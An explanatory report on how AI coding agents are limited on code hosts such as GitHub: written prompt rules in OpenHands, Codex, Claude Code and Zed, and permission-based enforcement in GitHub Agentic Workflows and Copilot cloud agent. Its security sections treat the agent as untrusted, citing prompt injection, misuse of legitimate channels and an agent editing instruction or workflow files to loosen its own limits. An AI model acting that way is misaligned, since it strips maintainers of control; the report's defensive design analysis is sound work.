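# Limits on what AI agents may do on shared code platforms: one pull request per issue, preserving existing work, and API-only access

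## Code hosts, pull requests and what an AI agent can do there

A code host is a website that stores software projects and lets people work on them together. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is the largest, and GitLab is another. These sites hold much of the world's open-source software (software whose code anyone may read, copy and alter) and a great deal of private company code. AI coding agents have also worked on them since about 2025. A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, run commands and send changes to a code host. Given a one-line description of a task, it can produce a finished proposal without human help.

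Someone still has to read each proposed change (a pull request) and decide what to do with it, so some agents work under rules that limit what they may send. This report covers three of these rules. The first allows an agent to open at most one pull request for each reported problem (an issue). Under the second, which preserves existing work, the agent must update what is there instead of making a new version or overwriting the old one. The third, API-only access, requires the agent to use the platform's interface for programs instead of its website.

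### One bug, from report to fix

Suppose a small open-source program that renames photographs crashes whenever a file name contains an accented letter. The program's code sits in a repository, which holds the project's files and the history of every change to them. A user who runs into the crash opens issue 212. An issue is a numbered entry that reports a bug or asks for a change. *Using GitHub Issues*, course material from Imperial College London, compares issues to a to-do list in which the project can label an entry "bug" or "good first issue" and assign it to someone.

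Whoever takes on an issue starts with a branch, a separate line of the code that can be edited without changing the main version. People with write access, meaning permission to change the repository directly, can create the branch in the repository itself. Anyone else makes a fork, a copy of the whole repository under their own account. They don't need the original project's permission to send changes to their fork, according to GitHub's documentation page *Pull requests*. Open source depends on this arrangement to receive help from outsiders. It also lets anyone's agent prepare a change for a project whose members have never heard of the agent.

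The fixer edits the code and saves the edit as a commit, a recorded change with a short message describing it. GitHub advises in its workflow guide that each commit contain one complete, isolated change, so that someone can later undo it without undoing anything else. A push then sends the commits from the fixer's computer to the code host.

The next step is the pull request, which asks the project to merge the branch. Its page shows the description, discussion, commits, test results and "diff", a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code. If the description contains a phrase such as "fixes #212", GitHub links the pull request to that issue and closes the issue when the change is merged. An author who isn't ready can mark the pull request as a draft, which prevents anyone from merging it.

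Many projects run automated tests on every pull request. On GitHub they often use GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's scripts on GitHub's machines or the project's own. Our photo program might run its whole test suite three times, on Windows, macOS and Linux.

A maintainer, someone with the right to accept or reject changes, then reads the diff, comments on particular lines and perhaps asks for a test with an accented file name. The fixer pushes another commit to the same branch, which automatically updates the pull request, so there is no need to open a new one. Some repositories require a set number of approvals before merging. Finally, someone with write access either merges the pull request, which makes the change part of the main version, or closes it unmerged.

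### The same bug in the hands of an agent

GitHub sells an agent, Copilot cloud agent, that can do most of this. A maintainer opens issue 212 and picks "Copilot" as the assignee. The agent then reads the code, makes changes and runs tests in a temporary computing environment, according to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*. It creates the branch, writes the commit messages, pushes the commits and opens the pull request. A session lasts at most 59 minutes, and the agent can open exactly one pull request for each task. A project can also have the agent start automatically, either on a schedule or whenever someone opens an issue.

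GitHub restricts this agent during review. Since August 2025, the agent has acted on a comment only if the comment mentions it by name and the commenter has write access, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025). According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, approval from the person who requested the work does not count toward a repository's required approvals, and by default the project's Actions scripts run only after a person has looked at the change and allowed them to.

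Agents also review pull requests. Copilot has a separate code-review function, and in August GitHub (2026) extended its automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots. Days later, GitHub announced that these reviews could end in an approval that counts toward the required number (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The setting is off by default, but if an administrator turns it on, software can handle nearly every step between the bug report and the merge.

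The author shown on a pull request depends on the agent. Copilot cloud agent's pull requests show a bot as their author. An agent that runs on a developer's own computer usually uses the developer's login or an access token, a credential that lets a program act on the platform with a stated set of permissions. Its pull requests then appear under the developer's name. Sometimes a line in the commits credits the agent as co-author, and sometimes nothing shows that an agent was involved. The agent can do only what the credential allows. With a maintainer's full token, it could merge its own fix for issue 212, but with a token from someone outside the project, it could only fork the repository and propose the fix.

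Copilot's one-pull-request limit applies to only a small share of the public pull requests marked as an agent's, so the design of GitHub's own product is unlikely to settle the question for agents in general. Amplifying's *Agent Trends*, which tracks these pull requests, shows over a hundred times as many from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as from Copilot's agent.

### Three routes to the same button

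An agent can reach the code host through an API, the command line or a web browser. With an API (application programming interface), the platform defines which requests a program may make and the form of each answer. To open a pull request through the API, the agent sends its access token and a message with named fields for the repository, branch, title and description. The platform returns the number of the new pull request or an error code.

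An agent on the command line can use Git, the program that keeps a project's history. PHAC Modelling Hub's *GitHub flow demo using the command line* gives the usual sequence: `git checkout -b` makes a branch, `git add` and `git commit` record a change, and `git push` sends it to the code host. Issues and pull requests exist only on the code host, so to work with them the agent needs another tool, such as GitHub's command-line program, which turns each command into an API request. Some command-line agents check with their user as they work. Copilot's asks for permission before it changes a file or runs a command, according to GitHub's *Application card* for its agents.

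In a browser, the agent loads pages, types into boxes and clicks, as a person would. It can complete the whole workflow this way, including the merge, which an old GitHub guide described as pressing "the big green button". Copilot cloud agent has two sets of tools on by default, one for GitHub's own functions and one for Playwright, a program that controls a browser. However, an agent may well use the browser only to look at a web page it has just built.

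### What a surplus pull request costs

Suppose five well-meaning strangers each assign an agent to the same issue, and the project receives five pull requests by evening. It needs only one. Maintainers can close the other four with a click each, so the duplicates may seem to cause little trouble.

But the maintainer has to read the fixes to know which four. One might strip the accents from file names, and another might keep them but break on Japanese. In February 2026, GitHub wrote in *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, "The cost to create has dropped but the cost to review has not." The effort of contributing used to do some of the filtering. A contributor to a mailing-list project had to subscribe, learn the local customs, format the change correctly and argue for it, and most people who got that far had engaged with the project. GitHub concedes that this effort also kept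 many people out, and says most of today's contributors mean well, but their good intentions don't reduce the time a review takes.

Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, a widely used software installer for macOS, said in GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* that enthusiastic users were already sending "many pull requests that need near identical review" and that AI accelerated this. Each pull request may also be taking more work to review. Rojas reported in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (2026) that about 87% of agent-started pull requests change several files, compared with 79% of the rest. That gap is modest, and the number of files is a crude measure of how hard a change is to check.

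Five pull requests trigger five runs of the test suite, plus more each time an author pushes a correction, and every run uses machine time. Where the test scripts wait for approval, a maintainer also has to spend time inspecting the change before any test starts, because those scripts may have access to the project's passwords and keys.

The four surplus pull requests are in the same queue as everyone else's work, so a newcomer with a careful patch for another bug waits behind them. Reviewers may also become less willing to look at pull requests. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, an open-source agent project, said that knowing a contributor had not just opened five or ten worthless pull requests "makes it much easier to want to look". GitHub collected Tindle's and McQuaid's remarks to promote a new cap on open pull requests, so they are testimonials, not a representative sample, though both speakers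 do review pull requests.

The least visible problem is that the discussion is split, because each pull request has its own conversation. If a maintainer explains in one of them why the accents must stay, the people who opened the other four may never read it. A reviewer may point out a bug in one version while nobody mentions the same bug in another. When one fix is merged, issue 212 closes, but the competing pull requests stay open until somebody closes them, and by then they probably conflict with the new code.

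Further attempts at the same issue can be useful, since the third of five fixes may be the best. But maintainers have to spend time comparing the fixes, whether or not they wanted several to choose from.

### How much there is

Developers merged about 25 million pull requests on GitHub in January 2023. The monthly figure was 43 million in 2025, according to heise online's *GitHub* (2025), and over 90 million by June 2026, according to GitHub. More than half of the rise came in the last year or so.

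AI agents started 110 million pull requests on GitHub in September 2026. That was over 40% of the total, up from 17% in March. The figures come from *Octoverse* (2026), GitHub's yearly report on platform activity, and EconoTimes reported them in *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). GitHub dates the surge to around June and credits better models, better tools and more agents running in the cloud, without singling out any of them.

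Agents started about six times as many pull requests in September as in March, which puts the March figure at roughly 18 million, out of a total near 108 million. September's total then comes to at most 275 million. On these figures, pull requests with no detected agent also grew, from about 90 million to perhaps 165 million. Some of that growth probably came from agents that GitHub failed to detect, since it counts a pull request only if a recognisable agent wrote the first draft. Rojas notes that the company treats its count as a minimum.

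The totals also mix public and private repositories. Unlike a company that runs agents on its own code, a volunteer project has not chosen the reviewing work that agents create. For open source, AI World (2026) examined a million critical repositories and found that agents were credited as co-authors on 2% of pull requests in October 2025 and 10% in May 2026. Amplifying's tracker found signs of an agent in 32.5% of sampled public pull requests by late September. The methods differ too much to treat these figures as one series, but both show a share well above negligible. AI World also found that the share of rejected pull requests had fallen, which is evidence against the new pull requests being mostly low quality.

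GitHub is preparing for more activity. Smith (2026), in *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math. GitHub Is Rebuilding to Keep Up*, reports that its users made 7.38 billion commits in September, over five times the number a year earlier, and warns that test systems and code review will have to keep pace. Raman and Celenza (2026), in *Inside GitHub's new Git storage architecture*, describe a design that lets thousands of agents push to a single repository at once. Engineers can increase the number of pushes GitHub handles, but the maintainer of the photo program still has only one evening to review changes.

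Almost everyone agrees that a project can receive more contributions than its maintainers can review, but people disagree about who should set limits and how. An agent's operator can write limits into its instructions and trust it to follow them. The operator or the code host can also withhold permissions, so that a forbidden action fails even if the agent attempts it. A project can set its own cap on contributions or refuse agents that no person supervises. Some people would rather leave contributions unlimited and have machines sort them.

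## The rules as written into agents' instructions

The easiest way to limit an agent is to tell it what not to do. Most coding agents begin each task with a system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's request. Many can also load skills, which are instruction files for one kind of work. People who favour this approach put the limits in these instructions to stop the agent from submitting surplus pull requests that reviewers would have to open.

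OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, must follow all three rules: one pull request per issue, preserving existing work, and API-only access. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, reproduces OpenHands' system prompt in full. OpenHands' *github skill* is a shorter companion text that loads when a task mentions Git or GitHub.

### The OpenHands rules, clause by clause

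The prompt's section on pull requests first bars the agent from pushing code or opening a pull request unless someone explicitly asks. When the agent does open pull requests, it must "create only ONE per session/issue unless explicitly instructed otherwise". A session is one continuous conversation between a user and the agent.

OpenHands gives no reason for the limit of one pull request. It is probably meant to spare reviewers extra work, since an agent that abandons its first fix can produce a second and a third within minutes.

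Another clause requires the agent to add commits to an existing pull request rather than open a new one for the same issue. The prompt doesn't give a reason for this rule either, but it keeps the code, test results and review comments on one page. A similar rule for files requires the agent to edit the original and never leave versions such as `file_fix.py` and `file_simple.py` beside it. Both rules look like responses to an agent that started afresh when it should have edited existing work.

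While updating a pull request, the agent must "preserve the original PR title and purpose" and change the description only when necessary. OpenHands doesn't explain this rule either. Presumably, a reviewer who agreed to look at a crash fix shouldn't return to find that the pull request now introduces a new file-naming scheme. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), a review of proposed alternatives, identifies five roles of pull requests, including preserving the reasons for a change and for the project's decision to accept or reject it. If an agent changes a pull request's purpose partway through, the discussion no longer explains the code.

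The OpenHands prompt rules out pushing to the main branch or deleting repositories unless the user explicitly asks. The only reason it gives is that these actions are "potentially dangerous." A direct push skips the pull request and its review, so a mistake goes straight into the version that everyone else builds on.

The API rule appears twice in the prompt. A section on external services requires the agent to use the APIs of GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket instead of a browser whenever possible. The agent may use a browser if the user specifically requests it or if the API can't do the job. The other copy is under the heading "SECURITY", next to a clause that limits access tokens to uses the user has requested and would expect. Given the heading, the rule was evidently meant to improve security, but the prompt doesn't mention a particular threat. Efficiency may have been another reason. Elsewhere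 the prompt describes each action as "somewhat expensive", and opening a pull request takes one API request but many page loads and clicks in a browser.

The GitHub skill covers much of the same ground in stronger terms. On three points the two texts disagree:

| | System prompt | GitHub skill |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing to the main branch | Only if the user explicitly asks | Never |
| Title of an existing pull request | Keep the original | Update as necessary |
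| Using a web browser for GitHub | If the user asks, or if the API can't do the job | Never |

Neither text includes a rule for which one takes priority. An agent can satisfy both on the main branch and the browser by following the stricter version. The title is harder to reconcile, because if a crash fix has grown to cover file names in Japanese, the agent must either keep a title that is now too narrow or break the clause about preserving it.

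Unlike the prompt, the skill also requires the agent to leave a pull request as a draft until the user says it is ready for review, and to send the user a link after opening or updating one. OpenHands doesn't explain these requirements, but together they give the user a chance to check the pull request before a maintainer has to review it.

### How the wording changed

An early copy of the OpenHands system prompt, which ar08 uploaded to the model-sharing site Hugging Face, is only 592 bytes long, or about a hundred words, so it almost certainly had no section on pull requests. In an older part of OpenHands, ordinary software handled the choice between sending a new pull request and updating an existing one. All Hands AI, as the company behind OpenHands was then called, documented a separate function for each.

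By the middle of 2025 the rules had spread beyond OpenHands. That May, Mistral AI and All Hands AI released Devstral, a coding model. Wang and Neubig (2025) write in *Devstral* that it was trained to be compatible with OpenHands. *Devstral Small 1.0*, Mistral AI's page for the model, shows users how to load a system prompt supplied with it. The Devstral prompt distributed by LM Studio, which makes software for running models locally, includes word for word the three clauses on the number, updating and titles of pull requests. It also includes the warning about the main branch and the API rule from the security section. Anyone who ran Devstral with that prompt adopted OpenHands' rules, perhaps without noticing.

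The Devstral version doesn't require that someone ask for a pull request before the agent opens one. The May 2026 prompt puts that requirement at the top of the section and marks it "Important". OpenHands had gone from limiting how many pull requests the agent opened to limiting whether it opened any. The separate section on external services was also new, as was an instruction to credit OpenHands as co-author when the agent commits under a user's name, which lets a maintainer see that an agent took part.

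By June 2026 the default OpenHands prompt had reached 14,504 characters, according to *refactor(sdk): remove Jinja prompts superseded by the Python prompt registry* (VascoSch92, 2026), an OpenHands developer's proposal to delete old template files. OpenHands now assembles the prompt from sections written in Python, and the proposal aimed to remove a second copy that might come to differ from the first.

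The skill changed too, mostly in the tools it names. In the earlier version, the agent could send requests to GitHub's API with `curl`, a general-purpose program for web requests, but had to open pull requests with a dedicated tool called `create_pr`. OpenHands doesn't say why, but one advantage of a dedicated tool is that its programmers decide which fields it accepts, whereas with `curl` the model writes the whole request.

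The expanded skill in OpenHands' current repository for such files adds directions for handling review comments. The agent should consider whether each comment is worth acting on, and may politely decline. Before it marks a thread as resolved, it must reply there with either its reason for declining or the commit that fixed the problem.

A later version of OpenHands' skill tells the agent to first use authenticated GitHub tools provided through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services. The agent uses its token and direct API requests only if those tools are missing or the task explicitly needs raw access. A plausible motive is to keep the model from handling the token. The earlier version tells the agent to fix a failed login by writing the token into the repository's URL. An automated audit published by skills.sh (2026) in March criticised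 this practice. The audit found no sign of malicious code, but it also flagged that the agent was not required to get confirmation before high-impact actions.

### Rules for other agents

OpenAI sets a similar condition on publishing for its agent, Codex. The *yeet* skill commits, pushes and opens a pull request, and Codex may use it only when the user explicitly asks for all three steps together. The skill uses `gh`, GitHub's command-line program, and begins the pull request's title with "[codex]". A newer skill, *GitHub Publish Changes*, keeps the condition but opens a draft pull request through a connected GitHub app, with `gh` as the fallback. Under OpenAI's general *github* skill, Codex also tries the app before `gh` for issues, comments and labels. OpenHands has made a similar move from general commands to purpose-built connections.

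OpenAI's instructions on titles are the opposite of those in OpenHands' system prompt. OpenAI's *codex-pr-body*, a skill in Codex's own repository, has the agent edit the title and description to reflect what the pull request contains. Another copy of OpenHands' skill likewise has the agent check after each change that both still fit. The disagreement seems to be about what a title is for. If it records what reviewers agreed to look at, the agent should leave it alone, but if it describes the code, the agent should update it when the code changes.

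The closest available text for Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, is a prompt that appears to come from its instructions, published in October 2025 in *Create GitHub pull request* on josecasanova.pages.dev. The prompt requires the agent to use `gh` for every GitHub task, even when the user supplies a web link, and its steps for creating a pull request begin when the user asks for one. The text is over a year old, so the current wording may differ.

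Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, is stricter about work on the user's own machine. Zed's *Leaked Prompts*, a page where the company itself publishes the agent's instructions, bars the agent from committing changes or creating branches unless the user explicitly asks. If a commit is the obvious next step, the agent should ask whether to make it. The agent must also leave other people's changes alone unless told otherwise. Zed has no rule about pull requests, and has little need for one because the agent doesn't commit on its own initiative.

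GitHub builds the preference for updating existing pull requests into a command. According to GitHub's *Managing pull requests with the /pr command*, when a user of Copilot's command-line agent types `/pr create` on a branch that already has a pull request, the command updates that pull request. Neither the user nor the model has to apply the rule. But the command looks for an existing pull request by branch, so a new branch for the same issue can still get its own.

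These products use similar interfaces to GitHub. Nous Research also has its Hermes agent use `gh`, with direct API requests as a fallback. Since `gh` itself sends API requests, none of these methods involves operating GitHub's website by mouse and keyboard. The instructions from OpenHands, OpenAI and Zed all leave the user to decide when the agent shares its work, and Zed's also leave the user to decide when the work is committed. Numerical limits on pull requests are less common, and OpenHands is unusual in stating one so plainly.

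### One bug, two sessions

In the earlier example of issue 212, the photo program crashes on accented file names. On Monday, a maintainer adds the label `openhands` to the issue. According to OpenHands' documentation, this starts a run in the company's hosted service. The agent comments on the issue that it is working on it, and opens a pull request if it concludes that it has solved the problem.

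The agent's fix strips the accents from file names, so `été.jpg` becomes `ete.jpg`, and the agent opens pull request 213, "Fix crash on accented file names". On Tuesday a reviewer comments that users want their file names left as they are, and asks for a test. On Wednesday the maintainer starts a second session, in which the agent has no memory of the first.

Without the rules, the second session may well treat the job as new. The agent starts from the main version, where the bug still exists, writes a fix that keeps the accents, and opens pull request 219, "Support Unicode file names". The reviewer now has two pull requests for one bug. The comment about accents is on 213, so a person reading 219 can't see why the code keeps them. Someone has to close 213, and the reviewer has to read all of 219, including parts that differ from Monday's code for no particular reason.

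Now suppose the agent has the rules and the maintainer's request mentions pull request 213. The agent fetches that branch and pushes two commits to it, one that keeps the accents and one that adds the test. It replies under the reviewer's comment with the identifier of the commit containing the fix, then marks the thread as resolved. It keeps the title, which is still accurate, but corrects the statement in the description that the change would strip the accents. The reviewer reads only the changes made since Tuesday.

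An agent can follow an instruction to update the existing pull request only if it can reach the old branch. In *Is creating new tasks in Codex the only way to update branches?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a Codex user reported that the agent's environment had no link back to the repository on GitHub. The user asked whether every follow-up therefore required a new task, branch and pull request. Someone replied that a feature for updating pull requests had shipped. Before then, the instruction would have been useless to anyone in that user's position.

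### The case for written rules

OpenHands' clauses on number, updating and title total 49 words. Adding them requires no new software or cooperation from GitHub, and their writer can revise them the same day. But wording in one part of a prompt can affect behaviour in another. When VascoSch92 proposed the clean-up of OpenHands' templates, the project's automated reviewer did not approve it and left the decision to a human maintainer, partly because changes to the prompt can alter how the agent behaves.

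The same text can work in many products. In April, GitHub (2026) added a command for installing skills, which follow an open specification and run in Copilot, Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI, among others. One registry counted 27 installations of OpenHands' GitHub skill for Claude Code and 25 each for Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI. These numbers are tiny, but they show people using one company's rules in its competitors' agents. Researchers reuse the texts too. The issue-fixing experiments in *CodeScout* (2026) used the default prompt from OpenHands' development kit. However, another company's agent may lack the `create_pr` tool that the skill requires.

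A written rule also allows exceptions. A maintainer who wants to compare three designs for a new feature can ask for three pull requests, because the rule applies "unless explicitly instructed otherwise." With a fixed cap, someone would have to change the setting first and restore it afterward.

The best argument for instructions, though, is that they can refer to what a change is for. An access token can allow an agent to open pull requests or stop it, but can't distinguish a second attempt at issue 212 from a first attempt at issue 230, because both are the same kind of API request. Applying the phrases "the same issue", "purpose" and "in ways the user would expect" takes judgement, which a language model can at least attempt.

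The widespread use of a prompt doesn't show whether models follow it. For example, *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* scored its agent's fixes by running tests. The agent had a command line, a file editor and a way to signal that it had finished, but no browser, and its tasks never called for a pull request, so most of the prompt's clauses about GitHub didn't apply.

### Gaps in the wording

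"One per session/issue" could mean one pull request per session or one per issue. If a user asks for fixes to issues 212 and 230 in one session, a per-session limit means putting two unrelated changes into one pull request. A per-issue limit is better for reviewers because it allows two pull requests, so they can accept one fix and reject the other. In the photo program's case, there was one issue but two sessions. If the maintainer had typed only "fix issue 212" on Wednesday, an agent counting by session could have opened pull request 219 and still kept to its limit.

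The clause about updating doesn't reliably close this gap. It applies "when working with an existing PR", and on Wednesday the agent would know of pull request 213 only if somebody mentioned it or the agent searched for it. The OpenHands texts don't instruct it to search. Coder's *pull-requests* skill, written for one of the company's own repositories, instructs the agent to list the open pull requests for its current branch before opening a new one, and to update an existing one if it finds it. But the search covers only that branch and the agent's own account, so it would miss the agent's earlier fix on a different branch or someone else's fix for the same bug.

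Even Zed's instructions address duplicated effort only among the helpers that an agent starts itself, not between that agent and other people's agents. The agent should divide the files among its helpers so that no two edit the same part.

A better rule could simply tell the agent to search the project for open pull requests that mention the issue before starting, and to stop if it finds one. The search would take a request or two. It would help most when the earlier attempt is hours or days old. If five people assign agents to issue 212 within ten minutes, all five searches may find nothing because no agent has opened a pull request yet.

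It is also not entirely clear whose request counts. OpenHands code from 2025, in a copy on Hugging Face, lets the product attach extra instructions to a session, and the programmers' example is a reminder to open a pull request after dealing with issue 1234. In that case, software supplies the explicit request that the prompt requires. That seems reasonable when a maintainer has just labelled the issue, but less so when a schedule that someone set up months ago and forgot started the run.

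In the OpenHands texts, most exceptions are up to the user, who runs the agent and may have no connection with the project that receives the work. Under an older *System Prompt of Codex*, the agent also had to follow any directions about pull request descriptions in AGENTS.md, a file in which a project can leave instructions for agents. OpenHands' limit of one pull request has no provision for instructions from the project. Five strangers can each run an agent on the same issue, and the maintainer will receive five pull requests even though every agent obeyed the limit.

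## Enforcing the limits through permissions

An agent can break a written rule because it misreads its instructions, loses track of them during a long task or picks up different ones from a web page. Some people therefore want to build the limit into the software around the agent, so that a second pull request for the same issue fails whatever the agent decides.

GitHub's attempt at this is GitHub Agentic Workflows. Maintainers describe a recurring job in plain English, such as labelling new issues or finding out why a test failed, in a text file with settings at the top. A compiler turns the file into an ordinary GitHub Actions script, which runs an agent such as Copilot, Claude or Codex. GitHub opened the product to public preview in June (GitHub, 2026). It became generally available on free and paid plans on October 28, as Rojas reported in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches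 general availability* (2026).

### Treating the agent as untrusted

GitHub's *Under the hood*, an account of the product's security design, assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, and will misuse the channels it legitimately has. One reason is that agents act unsupervised on text from strangers, which may contain planted instructions (prompt injection). The other is that all steps in an ordinary Actions run share the same access, so a misbehaving agent could find another step's passwords.

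GitHub gives the agent no secrets. The agent runs in a container, a sealed-off part of the machine, with restricted internet access. A separate program holds the key to the language model and passes the agent's requests to the model. The agent's GitHub token lets it read the repository but not change it.

GitHub notes that a rogue agent without access to secrets can still overwhelm maintainers with pointless issues and pull requests. The design therefore also limits what the agent can send, and ordinary software applies these limits after the agent has finished.

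### From request to pull request

A safe output is a write that the agent can request but not perform itself. Suppose a run starts on issue 212, the crash on accented file names. The agent commits a fix to its own copy of the photo program, then calls the `create_pull_request` tool with a title and a description. A small server checks that the request has the right fields, adds it to a file, and returns a success message. The message means only that the request has been recorded, and nothing appears on GitHub yet.

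When the agent finishes, the run passes the file to a second job, which has permission to write. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) fixes the order of the checks. The job first compares the number of requests of each type with the limits. It then cleans the text, for example by disabling mentions that would notify people unnecessarily, and, if the project has a list of approved sites, removes links to any others. Next, it confirms that the agent may write to the target repository. The job calls GitHub's API only after these checks.

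To open a pull request, the job first applies the agent's changes to a new branch and pushes the branch. If someone has changed the main version in the meantime, the job tries to combine both sets of changes. If they conflict, the job bases the pull request on the older version and leaves the conflict for a person to resolve.

These checks don't test whether a fix is good, so a pull request that strips every accent from users' file names would pass. GitHub acknowledges in the specification that an agent may still produce plausible but inappropriate content within its limits.

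### Settings for each rule

Most of the written rules have a matching setting. The defaults below come from the specification, GitHub's *Safe Outputs* as of late November, and GitHub's more detailed *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*.

| Written rule | How the product enforces it | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Open one pull request | `max` under `create-pull-request` | 1 per run |
| Add commits to the existing pull request | `push-to-pull-request-branch` | Off; once enabled, 1 push per run |
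| Keep the description | `operation` under `update-pull-request` | New text goes after the old |
| Keep the title | `title: false` under `update-pull-request` | The agent may replace the title |
| Leave the pull request as a draft | `draft` under `create-pull-request` | Draft |
| Don't merge into the main branch | The merge output refuses | Always |
| Use the API, not a browser | Only the second job can write, and it uses the API | Always |

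The API rule needs no setting because the agent has no login that would let it press a button on GitHub's website. The merge rule needs none either, since the merge output always refuses to merge into the repository's default branch. The other rules depend on what the project's members write in the file. For issue 212, the settings could be as short as this:

```yaml
on:
  issues:
    types: [opened]
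permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: read
safe-outputs:
  create-pull-request:
    max: 1
    draft: true
    title-prefix: "[agent] "
    expires: 14
```

The author writes the task below the settings, telling the agent to fix the bug in the issue that started this run and add a test. The `max` and `draft` lines only repeat the defaults. The title prefix marks the agent's work, and `expires` closes the pull request if it is still open after 14 days. Because the run started from an issue, GitHub adds "Fixes #212" to the description unless the agent has already linked the issue that way.

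If the agent requests a pull request that strips the accents, then writes a better fix and requests another that keeps them, GitHub's specification requires the job to reject both. Because two requests exceed the limit of one, the job stops before calling the API and reports an error that lists both titles and explains how to raise the limit. GitHub's reason is that carrying out only some of the requests could leave the project in an inconsistent state.

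The maintainer gets no fix for issue 212, even though the agent produced two. This protects the review queue but wastes the run, so it still makes sense to state the limit in the agent's instructions. An agent that knows the limit can put the better fix in the same branch before opening its one pull request.

The limit applies to each run, but in this configuration that usually means one pull request per issue, because a user opens issue 212 only once, which starts one run. With a different trigger, such as a nightly schedule or a comment, the same issue can lead to several runs. A second user's report of the crash, filed as issue 215, also starts its own run.

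GitHub has better protection against repeats for issues than for pull requests. With `deduplicate-by-title`, the software drops a new issue if its title matches that of an open or recently closed one, either exactly or within a chosen number of changed characters. With `close-older-issues`, it closes up to ten earlier issues from the same workflow after creating a new one, which suits weekly reports. Both settings work across runs but are off by default, and GitHub documents them only for creating issues. Matching titles would be a weak test for pull requests anyway, because repeats can have different titles, like "Fix crash on accented file names" and "Support Unicode file names" in the earlier example.

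### Protecting work that already exists

A separate workflow can handle updates to existing pull requests. For example, a reviewer's comment asking for changes on pull request 213 could start a workflow that enables `push-to-pull-request-branch` but not `create-pull-request`. The agent then has no tool for requesting a new pull request, which is stricter than a cap of one. By default, it can push only to the pull request that started the run. The workflow's author can also require a label or title prefix, so that the agent can update pull requests marked "[agent]" but not a colleague's.

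Titles have less protection than descriptions. Once a project enables `update-pull-request`, the agent can replace the title by default. A project that wants agents to keep the original title, as OpenHands' system prompt instructs, has to add `title: false`.

The draft setting is stricter because, according to GitHub, the author's choice is a policy that the agent can't override during the run. The agent can mark a draft as ready for review only if the author has enabled a separate safe output for doing so. OpenHands' skill instructs the agent to leave a pull request as a draft until the user says otherwise, while GitHub's software enforces the draft setting.

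By default, the second job also rejects any pull request that changes protected files. These include agent instruction files such as `AGENTS.md`, the README, lists of the outside packages a program needs, and the `.github` folder, where the project keeps its workflows. This stops an agent from loosening its own limits in a pull request that a tired reviewer might approve, but it also blocks some legitimate changes. For example, if the photo program is written in Python and the best fix needs a new library, the agent has to edit `requirements.txt`, and the job rejects the whole change. The author can instead have the software open an issue that asks a person to review the edit.

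Closing pull requests requires more caution than the defaults provide. An example on GitHub's page from May shows a default limit of one closure per run for `close-pull-request`, but the November documentation lists ten. The output is off unless the author enables it, and by default it covers only the pull request that started the run. An author who extends it to every pull request should also require a label. Otherwise, one bad run could close ten people's pull requests, although they could reopen them.

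### When an update becomes a second pull request

Two of the rules can conflict. For example, a reviewer might push a test to the branch for pull request 213 while the agent is revising it. Because the agent started from a version without that test, accepting an ordinary push from it would drop the reviewer's commit from the branch. Git therefore rejects the push as a non-fast-forward update.

The software could force the push and discard the reviewer's test, or give up and discard the agent's revision. By default, GitHub keeps both by opening another pull request to merge the agent's changes into pull request 213's branch. So an agent told to update existing work has produced a second pull request for issue 212. The cap on new pull requests probably doesn't count it, since GitHub counts each type of request separately and the agent requested only a push.

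Opening a second pull request into the first one's branch is a reasonable default. The extra pull request takes some time to read, though it shows only the agent's latest changes, while a lost commit may take someone an afternoon to redo. But the discussion is now in two places, and the reviewer has to merge one pull request into the other before merging the result.

A project can turn the fallback off with `fallback-as-pull-request: false`. The push then fails, and GitHub cancels the agent's other requests from that run, such as a reply to the reviewer that the problem is fixed. Someone can rerun the agent on the updated branch, which may be better for small changes because a rerun usually takes less of a person's time than a second review.

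The size limits may cause a similar conflict. A new pull request may contain up to 1,024 kilobytes of changes in 100 files. For pushes to an existing pull request, the October specification sets a default limit of 10 kilobytes, which the author can raise to 100. If both figures are current, an agent with a 50-kilobyte revision could by default submit it as a new pull request but not push it to the existing one, where the discussion is.

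GitHub has one setting that resolves a conflict by overwriting. If an author turns on both `preserve-branch-name` and `recreate-ref`, and the agent chooses the name of an existing branch, the software deletes that branch and recreates it from the agent's copy. GitHub intends this for long-lived branches whose last pull request has been merged. On a branch still under review, it could discard a colleague's commits, as a force-push would.

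### The Copilot cloud agent's single branch

Copilot cloud agent, which starts when a maintainer assigns an issue to "Copilot", has built-in limits. According to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, a training unit from this spring, the agent can create and push to only branches whose names begin with `copilot/`, and its credentials don't allow it to run `git push` directly. It therefore can't write to the main branch or to a colleague's branch that lacks this prefix.

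Microsoft also lists the limit of one pull request per task. GitHub's documentation still included it in September, along with a limit of one branch at a time. However, the agent no longer has to open a pull request. On GitHub's website, a user can have it research a problem and change code on a branch, and decide later whether to open a pull request.

According to Microsoft's unit, the agent can't change a pull request it didn't create. But GitHub's newer page tells users to mention `@copilot` on an existing pull request to ask for changes, and it doesn't limit this to pull requests Copilot created. GitHub has probably relaxed the rule since the spring. If so, Copilot can now add to a person's pull request instead of opening a competing one, but the branch-name restriction may no longer protect other people's branches.

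Copilot's limit also applies per task, so two tasks for issue 212 can produce two pull requests. GitHub advises users to split complex work into smaller tasks so that each fits into a session. This helps reviewers by giving them smaller changes to read, but it increases the number of pull requests.

The agent must also follow the project's branch rules. For example, if a repository accepts commits only from named authors, GitHub blocks Copilot unless an administrator grants it an exception.

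### Limits that end with the run

The most common complaint about a per-run cap is that pull requests can still pile up across runs. A workflow that runs every night and opens at most one pull request each time can leave thirty in the queue by the end of the month.

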